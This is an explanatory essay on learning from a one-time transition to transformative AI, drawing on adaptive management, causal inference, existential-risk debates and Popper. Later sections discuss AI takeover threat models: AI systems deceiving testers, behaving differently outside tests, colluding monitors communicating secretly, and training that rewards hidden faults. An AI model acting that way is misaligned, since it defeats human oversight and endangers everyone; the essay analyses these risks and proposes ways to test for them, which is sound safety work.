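# Learning from a transition that happens only once: civilization as an experiment without replicates or controls

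## Adaptive management, and what changes when there is only one trial

Adaptive management is a way of running a fishery, a forest or a river so that each policy is also an experiment. Managers write down rival hypotheses about how the system works, choose actions whose outcomes would distinguish between them, monitor what happens and revise the policy. Rist's *Adaptive management* traces the approach to the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters, who developed it in the mid-1970s, partly out of frustration with attempts to predict ecosystems from models.

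Adaptive management works by comparison. An agency that changes the fishing rules on five lakes and leaves five similar lakes alone can see what the new rules did. The transition to transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) offers no such comparison at its largest scale, because humanity will go through it once and there is no second civilization to compare with. It is therefore unclear how much people can learn about whether their policies are working, and whether they can learn it in time to act. Possible substitutes for the missing comparison include small reversible steps, societies that develop in parallel, close study of a single case, modelled histories in which the change never happened, and introducing the technology region by region.

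### What an experiment compares

Suppose a fisheries agency wants to know whether closing a lake to anglers for a year raises the number of trout. The lake is the *unit*, the thing the agency applies a policy to and compares with others of its kind. Closure is the treatment. The agency closes Lake A, and a year later a survey finds 1,300 trout, up from 1,000.

A mild winter, rather than the closure, might have caused the rise of 300. Lake B, a similar lake that stayed open, went from 1,000 to 1,200 trout over the same year. Lake B is a *control*, a comparable unit without the treatment, and the comparison suggests that the closure added about 100 trout, not 300. The difference between a single pair of lakes could still be due to chance, so the agency closes several more lakes, independently of one another. Each is a *replicate*, and a difference that recurs across many replicates is hard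 to attribute to chance.

What the agency really wants to know is how many trout Lake A would have held this year had it stayed open. That number is the *counterfactual*. If Y stands for the number of trout, the effect of the treatment on unit i is

Y_i(treated) − Y_i(untreated)

and only one of the two terms ever becomes visible. For Lake A the first is 1,300. The second is lost for good, and the 1,200 from Lake B merely stands in for it. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

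Holland describes two general ways around this problem. In his "scientific solution", an experimenter may assume that two units are alike enough to swap, as laboratory workers do with carefully prepared samples, or may use one unit twice, first without the treatment and then with it. The second approach requires that the untreated response be the same whenever it is measured (temporal stability) and that the first exposure leave no trace on the unit (causal transience). A light switch meets both conditions well enough. Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over a large population, rather than the effect on an individual unit, by assigning the treatment by lottery. Both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Where effects differ widely between units, the average may also be irrelevant to the one unit of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate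 it".

None of these methods works for a whole civilization. Swapping units requires a second civilization, and averaging requires many. Using the same unit twice would require a society to try transformative AI and then return to its earlier condition, with its old institutions and expectations intact. Societies could not go back in this way after agriculture or industry. A change that happens once, to one unit, with no replicate and no control, is a *single run*.

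Having only one unit to study is a smaller obstacle if the change can be made more than once. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, responded to the common complaint that nobody can experiment on the Everglades because there is only one. He argued that measuring any effect means predicting what would have happened without the treatment. A control lake is one basis for that prediction and the lake's own past is another, and he saw no general reason to think the control much better unless the experimenter can pick many units at random. On the Columbia River, he suggested, dam operators could have alternated high spring flows with ordinary ones in two-year blocks, so that the river served as its own control. The situations he called really nasty are those in which managers cannot reverse the treatment. They then cannot rely on comparisons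 over time either, and a unit that gets the wrong treatment is lost.

### Trial and error, passive adaptation and active adaptation

In *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, Walters and Holling (1990) distinguish three forms of learning from policy, some more deliberate than others.

- **Trial and error** (they also call it evolutionary): early choices are more or less haphazard, and later choices come from the subset that gave better results.
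- **Passive adaptive management**: managers use the data they have to build one best model, and then act as though it were correct. As data come in, they update the model.
- **Active adaptive management**: managers keep several models in play. They choose a policy by weighing its expected short-term results against the long-term value of finding out which model is right.

An agency that adapts passively will set the trout quota at the level that is best according to its favoured model, while one that adapts actively may deliberately set a different quota on some lakes because its models give different predictions for that quota.

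Walters and Holling object to passive adaptive management for two reasons. First, it tends to confound the effects of management with those of the environment. In fisheries with more than fifty years of monitoring, scientists still argue bitterly over whether fishing or the environment caused the declines. Second, it can perpetuate a mistake. The right and wrong models may predict the same results as long as managers act as if the wrong one were true, and then no amount of monitoring will show which is right.

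Walters and Holling use the example of the Everglades, where the number of wading birds had fallen drastically. In 1985 managers adopted the Rainfall Plan, which released water into the national park in roughly its natural seasonal pattern. They justified the plan with a single hypothesis, that the animals need that pattern. Walters and Holling point to two other hypotheses. At least one species, the White Ibis, may have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas, perhaps because of changes there. Or the birds may have depended on marshes at the edge of the system that farms and towns had since drained, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either hypothesis is right, the birds will not recover, and monitoring inside the experimental area will not show why. An active adaptive process would have started from all three hypotheses and might well have led to a different experiment over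 a larger area.

Even active adaptive management falls short of a laboratory experiment. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, compares ways of learning and classes adaptive management as quasi-experiments in the field, which can support strong inference but may not yield prediction or control in time. Delay is a drawback in managing a river, but when a change happens only once, a late answer may be useless.

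### Ten units and a risky policy

Walters and Holling use a hypothetical case to quantify the value of being able to compare. An agency manages ten similar units, such as lakes, fish populations or areas of land, all under a baseline policy. It is considering an experimental policy that might be better. On the conservative hypothesis, the baseline is already the best policy available, and the new one would halve the yield. On the optimistic hypothesis, the new policy would raise the yield by a fifth.

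| Policy | Yield per unit if the conservative hypothesis is true | Yield per unit if the optimistic hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experimental | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Let p be the probability that the conservative hypothesis is true, which is to say the probability that the new policy fails. The expected yield of the experimental policy is then

0.5p + 1.2(1 − p) = 1.2 − 0.7p

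while the baseline yields 1.0 whatever happens. If the agency must treat all ten units alike and ignores anything it might learn, it should switch only when 1.2 − 0.7p is greater than 1.0. That means p must be below 0.2/0.7, or 2/7, about 29%. At any higher probability of failure the agency leaves things as they are. It then collects no data on the new policy, so p never moves.

Now let the agency treat some of the units and watch what happens. After each year it updates p by Bayes' theorem:

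new p = L × p / [L × p + L′ × (1 − p)]

Here L is the likelihood of the observed yields under the conservative hypothesis, and L′ is their likelihood under the optimistic one. In Walters and Holling's example, each unit's yield varies randomly around its mean with a variance of 0.25.

A simplified version, using their figures, shows where the gain comes from. Suppose p is 0.4, too high for a wholesale switch. The agency tries the new policy on one unit for one year, which lowers that year's expected yield by 0.08. If the unit yields 1.2, p drops to about 0.20, below the threshold, and the agency extends the policy to all ten units. If it yields 0.5, p rises to about 0.64 and the agency drops the policy. Random variation will sometimes lead the agency to the wrong choice, but averaged over every possible result, the trial still adds about 0.47 to the ten units' total expected yield in each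 later year. This yearly gain is larger than the one-time loss because what the agency learns from one unit applies to the other nine as well.

Walters and Holling did the full calculation, in which the agency can choose a new number of units every year. They worked backward in time, calculating at each step how valuable the information from a trial would be for later decisions. When the units vary independently, the best policy is to treat all ten as long as p is below roughly 0.45, and fewer as p rises further. Between 2/7 and 0.45, then, taking the value of learning into account changes the agency's choice from treating no units to treating all ten. Standard scientific practice would instead treat five units and leave five alone every year to get the most precise comparison.

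Correlation between the units reduces the gain. If one warm year raises the yield everywhere, ten good results may all reflect the same weather. Walters and Holling found that in this case the agency should treat fewer units and should give up experimenting altogether at a lower probability of failure. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective number of units*. For example, ten units whose random variation has a pairwise correlation of 0.5 estimate an average about as precisely as two independent units. If the agency has left some units untreated, and they undergo the same shock, they can help it subtract the shock's effect.

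With only one unit, the trial in the simplified version still causes a loss of 0.08, and the information is worth about 0.047 a year, a tenth of what it was. That would still make up the loss within two years. But the calculation assumes that the trial's effects vanish after a year and that everyone knows what the baseline would have yielded, and managers of a real river or fishery can seldom count on either. Walters and Holling judge that for single, unique systems the balance of learning and risk often does not favour experimental disturbance, and that this changes drastically once there are many similar units. Where replication is impossible and large disturbances are too dangerous, they expect managers to work in a "twilight of uncertainty", perhaps permanently.

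A large enough prize can justify disturbing a single system. Managers on the Fraser River in British Columbia adopted an active approach after analyses suggested that a larger stock of sockeye salmon might be worth as much as half a billion dollars more to the fishing industry. In an illustrative table from Walters and Holling, success doubles the yield, and the experiment is worth trying even if the probability of failure is almost two-thirds. But the disturbance also has to be large. In the harvest problems that researchers had solved by computer, the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because minor experiments lowered the yield without teaching much. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about a unique system through small changes.

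All of this assumes that the agency will face the same choice again next year. If it won't, the trial has no value, at least for the unit that undergoes it, because the result arrives after the only decision it could have informed.

### How often agencies have carried it out

The record of adaptive management is poor even where the conditions for it are good. Walters reported in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 planning exercises for river and coastal ecosystems over twenty years. Seven led to relatively large experiments, and two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not find an experimental policy that looked practical. The rest either ended with no visible product or got stuck in endless model building. Walters blamed a belief that detailed models could replace field tests, fear of cost and ecological risk, self-interest within agencies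 and research groups, and conflicts among ecological values.

This is one practitioner's caseload, not a random sample, but his later and wider count suggests the same conclusion. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters put the number of attempts at more than 100 and judged most of them failures, meaning that no experimental programme ever began. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer are a little more hopeful in *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013). They find that authors overuse the term, but that a small and growing number of projects apply the method effectively.

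Adaptive management has worked for waterfowl hunting regulations in the United States. Since 1995, managers have kept several competing population models, used Bayes' theorem to update the weight on each, and set each season's rules accordingly. *Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, cites the programme as a rare example of sustained learning. The programme's advantage is repetition, since managers count the birds and decide on the rules again every year.

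Johnson and Pine make such repetition a condition of adaptive management. They give agencies a list of screening questions and advise them to use another method if the answer to any is no. Does the decision maker have legal authority over the problem? Can the parties reconcile their values well enough to agree on objectives? Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and can monitoring check the predictions? Can the decision be changed later? Does the decision recur, rather than being a "one-off"? They also exclude problems with many decision makers pursuing their own agendas, and problems where the uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people do not know what they do not know. The transition to transformative AI, taken as a whole, fails most of these criteria.

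### An experiment that nobody can repeat

The best-known description of an experiment that can be run only once comes from geophysics. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess published a paper on what happens to the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Most scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb nearly all of it. Revelle had worked out that the oceans need to absorb only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggested, because of the way carbon compounds react in seawater. Near the end of the paper, he and Suess remarked that human beings were conducting a "large scale geophysical experiment", one that "could not have happened in the past nor be reproduced in the future".

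According to the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021), Revelle meant the sentence to point out a fascinating opportunity for research, though people now tend to read it as a warning. He had some concern about harm in the long run, but "experiment" was a benign word to him. As late as 1966 he wrote that the rise in carbon dioxide should probably arouse more curiosity than apprehension.

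Burning fossil fuels was hardly an experiment by the standards of Walters and Holling. Nobody did it in order to learn from the result, and there was no untreated Earth for comparison, although climate scientists have since used models to simulate one. Yet Revelle learned something important about the outcome well before it arrived, using chemical data that others had tabulated in the 1930s. People can repeatedly test parts of a process that happens only once. For example, chemists can test as many samples of seawater as they need, even though there is only one ocean.

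### Where the AI transition has many units, and where it has one

The Columbia River Basin is a useful model for sorting those parts. Walters and Holling describe a programme there that cost about $100 million a year and aimed to help salmon populations that dams had damaged. Managers could repeat some measures almost without limit, such as improving the habitat in small streams. They could repeat others only a few times, such as large hatcheries or better fish passage at the upriver dams. They could not repeat a third group in space at all, because a change in ocean fishing or at the lower river dams reaches every population in the basin at once, including the controls for the smaller experiments.

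AI policy has a similar structure. There are many firms, schools, cities and states, and most of their decisions about AI recur. A company can give an AI system to half of its customer-service teams and compare complaints. A school district can introduce AI tutoring in some schools this year and in others next year. Cities can try different rules for automated permits, and states can pass different liability laws, although there are far fewer states than schools and no two are much alike. For such questions, adaptive management can work roughly as it does on lakes, provided that institutions carry it out better than in most of Walters's 25 cases. Starting the treatment at different dates, which Walters and Holling call a "staircase" design, can help separate its effect from the effect of the year it began.

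Two of the difficulties from the lakes are likely to be worse here. Firms that rent the same model share its faults, so a thousand adopters may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Firms also compete with each other. If a company with AI takes customers from a company without it, the control does worse because of the treatment, and the comparison exaggerates what AI adds to the economy as a whole. An effect of treating one unit on the outcome of another is called a *spillover*.

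For some outcomes, the problem is more basic than spillover because there is only one unit to observe. The world has a single distribution of power, and would still have only one if every government cooperated in a trial. Because power is relative, a state that gains a decisive advantage from AI makes its rivals weaker by comparison, so none of them can show what would have happened without it. A government can learn from a trial in its own country whether AI makes its army or tax office more effective, but nobody can learn from that trial how the balance among states will settle once they all have AI.

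The values that prevail in the long run are also a single outcome. Researchers could measure how AI advisers change people's opinions in one city by comparing them with people in another. But this wouldn't show which values prevail when every society has such advisers, because that also depends on how societies imitate, trade with and pressure one another. The outcome is also hard to judge. The agency in the trout example counts fish the same way before and after the closure, but a treatment that changes people's values partly shapes the people who later judge the result. They may approve of an outcome that those who made the decision would have rejected.

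The same technology can raise both questions that can be tested on many units and questions that cannot. Thousands of schools can serve as separate units for testing whether an AI tutor raises exam results. The value of an exam certificate once every pupil has such a tutor depends on the national labour market, and there are perhaps two hundred of those, many of them closely connected. If nearly all children everywhere learn from a handful of models, there is close to one unit for studying what that generation comes to believe.

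## The view that the decisive failure cannot be learned from

A fisheries agency that ruins one lake can apply the lesson to its other lakes. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the AI transition may involve a failure after which nobody could apply the lesson, because humanity would be extinct or would have permanently lost control of its future. The *decisive point* is the first moment when a failure would be too large to recover from, if there is such a moment. Proponents of this view mostly accept that researchers can learn a great deal before then, but they doubt it will be enough.

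### Why trial and error might not work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. With such risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." The usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time does not work, so people have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention in advance. He also warned that human attitudes to risk are a poor guide here, because they grew out of disasters that happened many times, such as earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents, and nobody has yet witnessed an existential disaster.

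Part of this argument is true by definition, since an existential catastrophe is one that humanity does not recover from. The definition leaves open how likely such a catastrophe is and how much people can find out beforehand. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared it might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but he reasons that people have to decide based on what they know at the time. He grants that people can learn from milder versions of a disaster. For example, small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent.

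A failure can also prevent people from learning without killing anyone at first, if nobody notices it in time. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, expects humanity to survive if this process works for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He therefore focuses on how the process could fail. Two already familiar possibilities were that AI might improve so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right straight away, and that an AI might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth thinks some quieter failures are at least as robust.

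Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers let the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. He sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The method corrects some faults, but it also favours any fault that raters tend to overlook.

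Testing can also miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread, but people later discover that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Repeated testing of the generator "does not, in general, tell us which questions we need to ask". His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm to people showed up only after decades of large-scale use, which no laboratory trial could have reproduced.

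Wentworth takes his last problem from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A campaigner can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that over a short period.

Leaded petrol is a weaker example than it first appears. Although the feedback loop took decades to close, governments did ban the additive. Wentworth's decision to concentrate on worlds where the loop fails is a way to choose research topics, and it gives no estimate of how common those worlds are.

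### Space probes and the Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, again argues that "Humanity only gets one shot at getting machine superintelligence right". ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI much more capable than any human. He supports his claim with cases in which competent people had only one attempt.

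In 1992 NASA launched the Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, chambers that simulated space, and essentially exact knowledge of the relevant physics. They lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on the ground had not reproduced those conditions.

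The Viking 1 lander is a better illustration, because its engineers had planned for mistakes. They built it to accept software updates from Earth, so they could correct errors remotely, and for six years they kept that ability. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the new code overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. After that, no update could reach the lander, including one to fix this error.

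Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France had learned from that war, but it had no chance to rebuild its defences after the German army came through the Ardennes forest in 1940. Several readers of the essay objected that a war is a single attempt for both sides, and Germany's attempt succeeded. A failure that cannot be undone is therefore not necessarily likely. Yudkowsky accepts that space probes succeed more often than not, and his argument that AI is worse depends on the further claim that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understands spacecraft.

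### When there would be a decisive point

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to clarify the claim that humanity must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". He points out that the phrase covers too much if taken literally. Someone killed by poison in a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake of drinking it, but nobody worries about this because the chance is so small. The phrase becomes useful when it refers to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People are safe from a takeover until AI systems have that ability, whatever the systems want, and afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do.

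Carlsmith distinguishes four types.

| Type of advantage | What is true once AI systems have it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Spreading power widely and keeping defences strong |
| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Relying less on AI to restrain other AI, and blocking secret communication |
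| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even separately | Very little, since the agents need not communicate |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they did so over a long period | Noticing and correcting each failure before the next |

The clearest decisive point comes when an agent first has a unilateral advantage, because from then on everyone's survival depends on that agent's motives. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid reaching this point and should try to.

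Carlsmith is more pessimistic about coordination. The obvious way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other capable AIs to monitor it or guard against hacking, but those AIs could take over if they all joined in. The decisive point would come when the group became both strong enough to take over and able to coordinate. He expects this to happen eventually if development continues unabated, though a takeover would still require the whole group to choose it.

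The decisive point is harder to define exactly when failures by different AI agents are correlated. If humans lost control only when every agent turned against them in the same minute, and the agents could not coordinate, the danger would be slight. The danger grows if the agents can turn over a longer period, since a war could tempt many of them at once, or one agent's visible attempt could lead others to join. But over months or years, people also have time to recover from one failure before the next. The decisive point then comes when failures begin to arrive faster than people can repair them.

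Carlsmith adds that an agent's chance of success is a matter of degree, so there may be a succession of systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last, with no obvious boundary between them. He also notes that people may not know when they are passing the decisive point. One reader of his analysis objected that humans could lose meaningful control without any AI being able to seize it, because competition rewards whoever leaves humans out of decisions. Wentworth's slow failures would fit this description.

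### How much carries over from weaker systems

People can still learn before the decisive point. Researchers can catch an AI in a failed takeover attempt and study it. Carlsmith notes that engineers got the Moon landing right the first time, as they generally do in such cases, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

Some researchers now think this will be enough. In early 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety the previous December because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because training one takes a great deal of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who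 leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

But Leike also told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode", since the models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem and that nobody had yet tested current methods on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many of these methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

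Yudkowsky expects that breakdown because researchers can safely experiment only on AI that cannot kill them, and an AI that reasons well will know which situation it is in. He compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars first shows little, because a sensible thief would repay it and wait for the billion. One commenter on the essay listed further differences between the system that is tested and the critical one. The critical system may have a new architecture or training process. It may behave differently when it can tell that it is no longer in a test. Or it may be sincere in the test and change its mind later, after months of work among thousands of copies of itself and exposure to arguments that no tester thought of. Realistic tests are much easier to build for rockets and cars, because they can't try to work out whether they are being tested.

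The same commenter suggested treating both "first" and "critical" in "first critical try" as matters of degree. The first launch into orbit was very much a first try, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the International Space Station, with new astronauts, is hardly one. On this view, the dispute is about how closely the last safe AI system will resemble the first dangerous one.

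Much of the argument under the essay was about whether critics had misread Yudkowsky as saying that early experiments teach nothing. He denies saying this. One of his defenders compared the question of whether they teach enough to whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered by pointing out that sales bring in money. Sam Marks, one of the critics, accepted that there will be critical tries but argued that the chance of catastrophe at each one depends heavily on preparation with weaker AI. He said that a forecast that leaves out this preparation will be substantially worse. He called the disagreement quantitative and said that the essay did nothing to settle it.

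Marks is right about this. The space probes show that careful testing can miss something fatal, but not how often, and the smooth progress that Garriga-Alonso relies on comes entirely from models that could not have taken over. Developers could get better evidence by publishing predictions of how each new model will behave, based only on tests of weaker ones, and recording how far off they were. If the errors grew as models became more capable, that would support Yudkowsky, while consistently small errors would support Marks, although the most important prediction would still be untested.

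### A gamble that ends all later choices

The ten lakes example from the previous section can show how much an unrecoverable loss changes a decision. The agency risked halving a lake's yield and could go back to the old policy a year later. Suppose instead that failure destroys the lake.

| Policy | Yearly yield if the new policy fails | Yearly yield if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
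| Experimental | 0 for ever | 1.2 |

If p is the probability of failure, the expected yield of the experiment in any year is 1.2(1 − p), which is greater than 1.0 only when p is below 1/6, or about 17%.

The loss matters even more when the agency plans further ahead. Suppose it has one lake, plans for ten years, and can see after the first year whether the policy has worked. If the agency loses only one year's yield in a failure, it gets 9 in total when the policy fails and 12 when it works, against 10 for doing nothing. The experiment is worth trying if p is below 2/3. If failure is permanent, the agency gets either 0 or 12, and the limit falls back to 1/6. A longer plan doesn't raise that limit. Information is valuable when it can change a later decision, but a permanent failure leaves the agency no later decisions to change.

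Suppose instead that the agency has ten lakes and can try the policy on one first. The policy works on all of them or on none. A failure loses ten years' yield from one lake, or 10. A success adds 0.2 from the trial lake in the first year and then 2 a year from all ten lakes for nine years, for a total of 18.2. The trial is worthwhile if 18.2(1 − p) > 10p, which holds for p below about 65%. Trying one lake first is also better than switching all ten at once unless p is below about 2%.

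This depends on the lakes being separate. If the new policy involves stocking a fish that might escape, a failure in one lake could destroy the others.

| What a failure destroys | Highest chance of failure at which the experiment still beats the baseline |
|---|---|
| One year's yield of the only lake | 67% |
| The only lake, permanently | 17% |
| One lake of ten, permanently | 65% |
| One lake of ten, with a 10% chance of losing all ten | 49% |
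| All ten lakes, because failure always spreads | 15% |

In the last case the trial is slightly worse than switching every lake at once, because it carries the same risk and delays the benefit by a year. Trying a dangerous AI system in one country first would be just as pointless if a failure there would spread to every other country.

For humanity, the arithmetic probably makes the gamble look better than it is. Extinction counts as a yield of zero, so by this arithmetic it would be worth betting everything on a coin toss if the prize were more than double the baseline. Many people would refuse that bet, whatever its expected value. Humanity may also face more than one such gamble, because if each generation of AI helps to build the next, several generations may each pass through a decisive point. Ten independent gambles with a 5% risk each carry a combined risk of ruin of about 40%.

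### What a clean record proves

People who have come through a danger are inclined to think it was smaller than they feared. There is a standard way to calculate how far a record without failures supports them. Suppose each trial fails with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is down to 5%, and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound:

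f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a single success the bound is 95%, so the record rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to 26% after ten successes and 3% after a hundred, and when the number of successes n is large, it is close to 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but any reason for thinking so has to come from outside the record.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and no all-out nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. If each year counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on the annual risk is still nearly 4%, and at that rate a war would be more likely than not within two decades. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks AI companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk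 society accepts from nuclear reactors. No record of successful deployments will be long enough to demonstrate that, so the evidence would have to come from understanding how the systems work.

Even these bounds assume that the trials are alike and independent, and a thousand uses of one model are not independent. If humanity gets safely past one decisive point, that is only one trial.

### Whether survivors undercount catastrophes

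The calculation also assumes that a failure would have shown up in the record, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to keep one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of risk based on history are therefore too low.

Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the probability that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and Q is the probability that humans survive it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors will find such a catastrophe in their past is

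PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the probability of a catastrophe (P) is 0.5 and the probability of surviving it (Q) is 0.1, then among 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe strikes 500 and leaves survivors on 50 of them. Together with the 500 planets it never struck, 550 are still inhabited, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their records. Survivors who estimated its probability from their own history would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and the paper concludes that history deserves no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly have killed everyone.

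Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument mainly to natural hazards for which the evidence comes from the Earth, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Nobody could find a recent crater from an asteroid 100 km across, however common such asteroids were. To correct for this, they suggest using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as counts of asteroids in orbits near the Earth.

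In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that some histories are unobservable but denies that this biases estimates of risk. He argues that survivors' records leave out the worst catastrophes, but that survival is itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose 1,000 planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of losing all life in a given period, and 1,000 are calm, with a 10% chance. Afterwards, no inhabited planet has a record of extinction, so the records alone don't distinguish the two kinds. But 500 dangerous planets and 900 calm ones still have inhabitants. Survivors who initially thought they were equally likely to live on either kind should now put the chance that their planet is dangerous at 500 in 1,400, or 36%. Bayes' theorem gives this result when survival is treated as ordinary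 evidence.

Toby Crisford had made a similar objection in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He could make the original argument work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people choose, in a very specific way, which group of observers they count themselves among. He finds the second assumption very problematic, and points out that Bostrom himself, in an earlier book, advised against trusting conclusions that depend heavily on this choice.

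The objections seem stronger than the argument. The factor of 5.5 is the ratio between the chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that survivors find one in their past, and survivors who know these differ need not confuse them. A clean record is therefore evidence of safety, and the zero-failure bound needs no correction. But for a transition that happens only once, the bound is so weak that a correction would hardly matter.

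### What evidence would show whether a decisive point exists

The failure itself would settle the question too late, so useful evidence has to be about the conditions that would make a decisive point possible. Those conditions differ among Carlsmith's four types.

A unilateral advantage requires one system to be far ahead of everything that might oppose it. Garriga-Alonso's three reasons for thinking this won't happen can all be checked. His argument would be weaker if a single training run produced a large jump in ability, if costs fell so far that a small group could build such a system in secret, or if the leading developer's advantage kept growing. Developers could also measure the gap directly by having each new model attack computer networks that slightly older models defend. If the defenders kept winning, a unilateral takeover would look less likely.

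The important question about coordination is whether AI systems will report the other AI systems they monitor. Testers can have one model prompt another to hide a fault, then count how often the second model reports it. A high rate of reporting would be reassuring only if the models could not detect the test. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because it could expose a plan early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

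The danger from correlated failures depends on how often serious failures happen and how long people take to contain them. Multiplying the two gives the average number of failures open at any time. With one failure every six months and a month to contain each, the average is about a sixth. With one a week and three months to contain each, it is 13. A public register of AI incidents, with the dates on which each began and ended, would show whether this number was rising or falling. It would also show whether failures clustered during wars and other emergencies, when short-term correlation is most dangerous.

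Finally, people can test whether they can still turn back. A hospital, a bank or a power grid could run for a week each year without its AI systems, using staff who had not specially prepared. The exercise should include the shutdown procedure, since Viking 1 was lost when its means of correction failed. Success every year would be good evidence that the institution could still recover from a failure of its AI. If its operators decided one year that the exercise had become too dangerous to run, that would be evidence that the institution could no longer recover from such a failure.

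## The view that small, correctable steps are enough

On one view, most of the difficulty of learning from a single transition to transformative AI disappears if humanity makes the transition in many small steps instead of one large one. Each step gives people a chance to notice a mistake and correct it before the next, while it is still easier to reverse, so they don't need a second civilization for comparison.

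Small steps are enough only if people correct errors quickly enough. If they take a step every t months and need d months to notice and repair an error, they take about d/t more steps before it is fixed. For example, if they take a step every month and need six months to notice and repair an error, they build about six more steps on the faulty one and may have to undo them all.

### Popper's argument for changing one institution at a time

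The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for small steps in *Ideal and Reality in Society*, a lecture he wrote in 1940 that is reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). He contrasts two kinds of reformer. The Utopian engineer designs an ideal society and rebuilds the existing one to match. Popper elsewhere also calls this approach holistic. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts.

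Popper's main objection to Utopian engineering is that knowledge of facts has to come from experience, and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding whole societies to predict the result. A mistake in a single institution does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. Large projects also make it harder to hear about mistakes, because a government that is rebuilding everything will face complaints for years and has to ignore many of them, including those that would have shown what was going wrong.

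Sweeping reform is also hard to learn from, even when everyone is listening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that when a reform involves many institutions at once, causes and effects become too difficult to untangle. Popper's rule, in a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* that Econlib discusses, is to avoid reforms that complex. Suppose a school brings in an AI tutor, a new exam and a new pay scale for teachers in the same term, and results fall. There are eight possible combinations of these changes, and the school has seen only two: none of the changes and all three. If it had made ten changes at once, it would have seen only two of 1,024 combinations.

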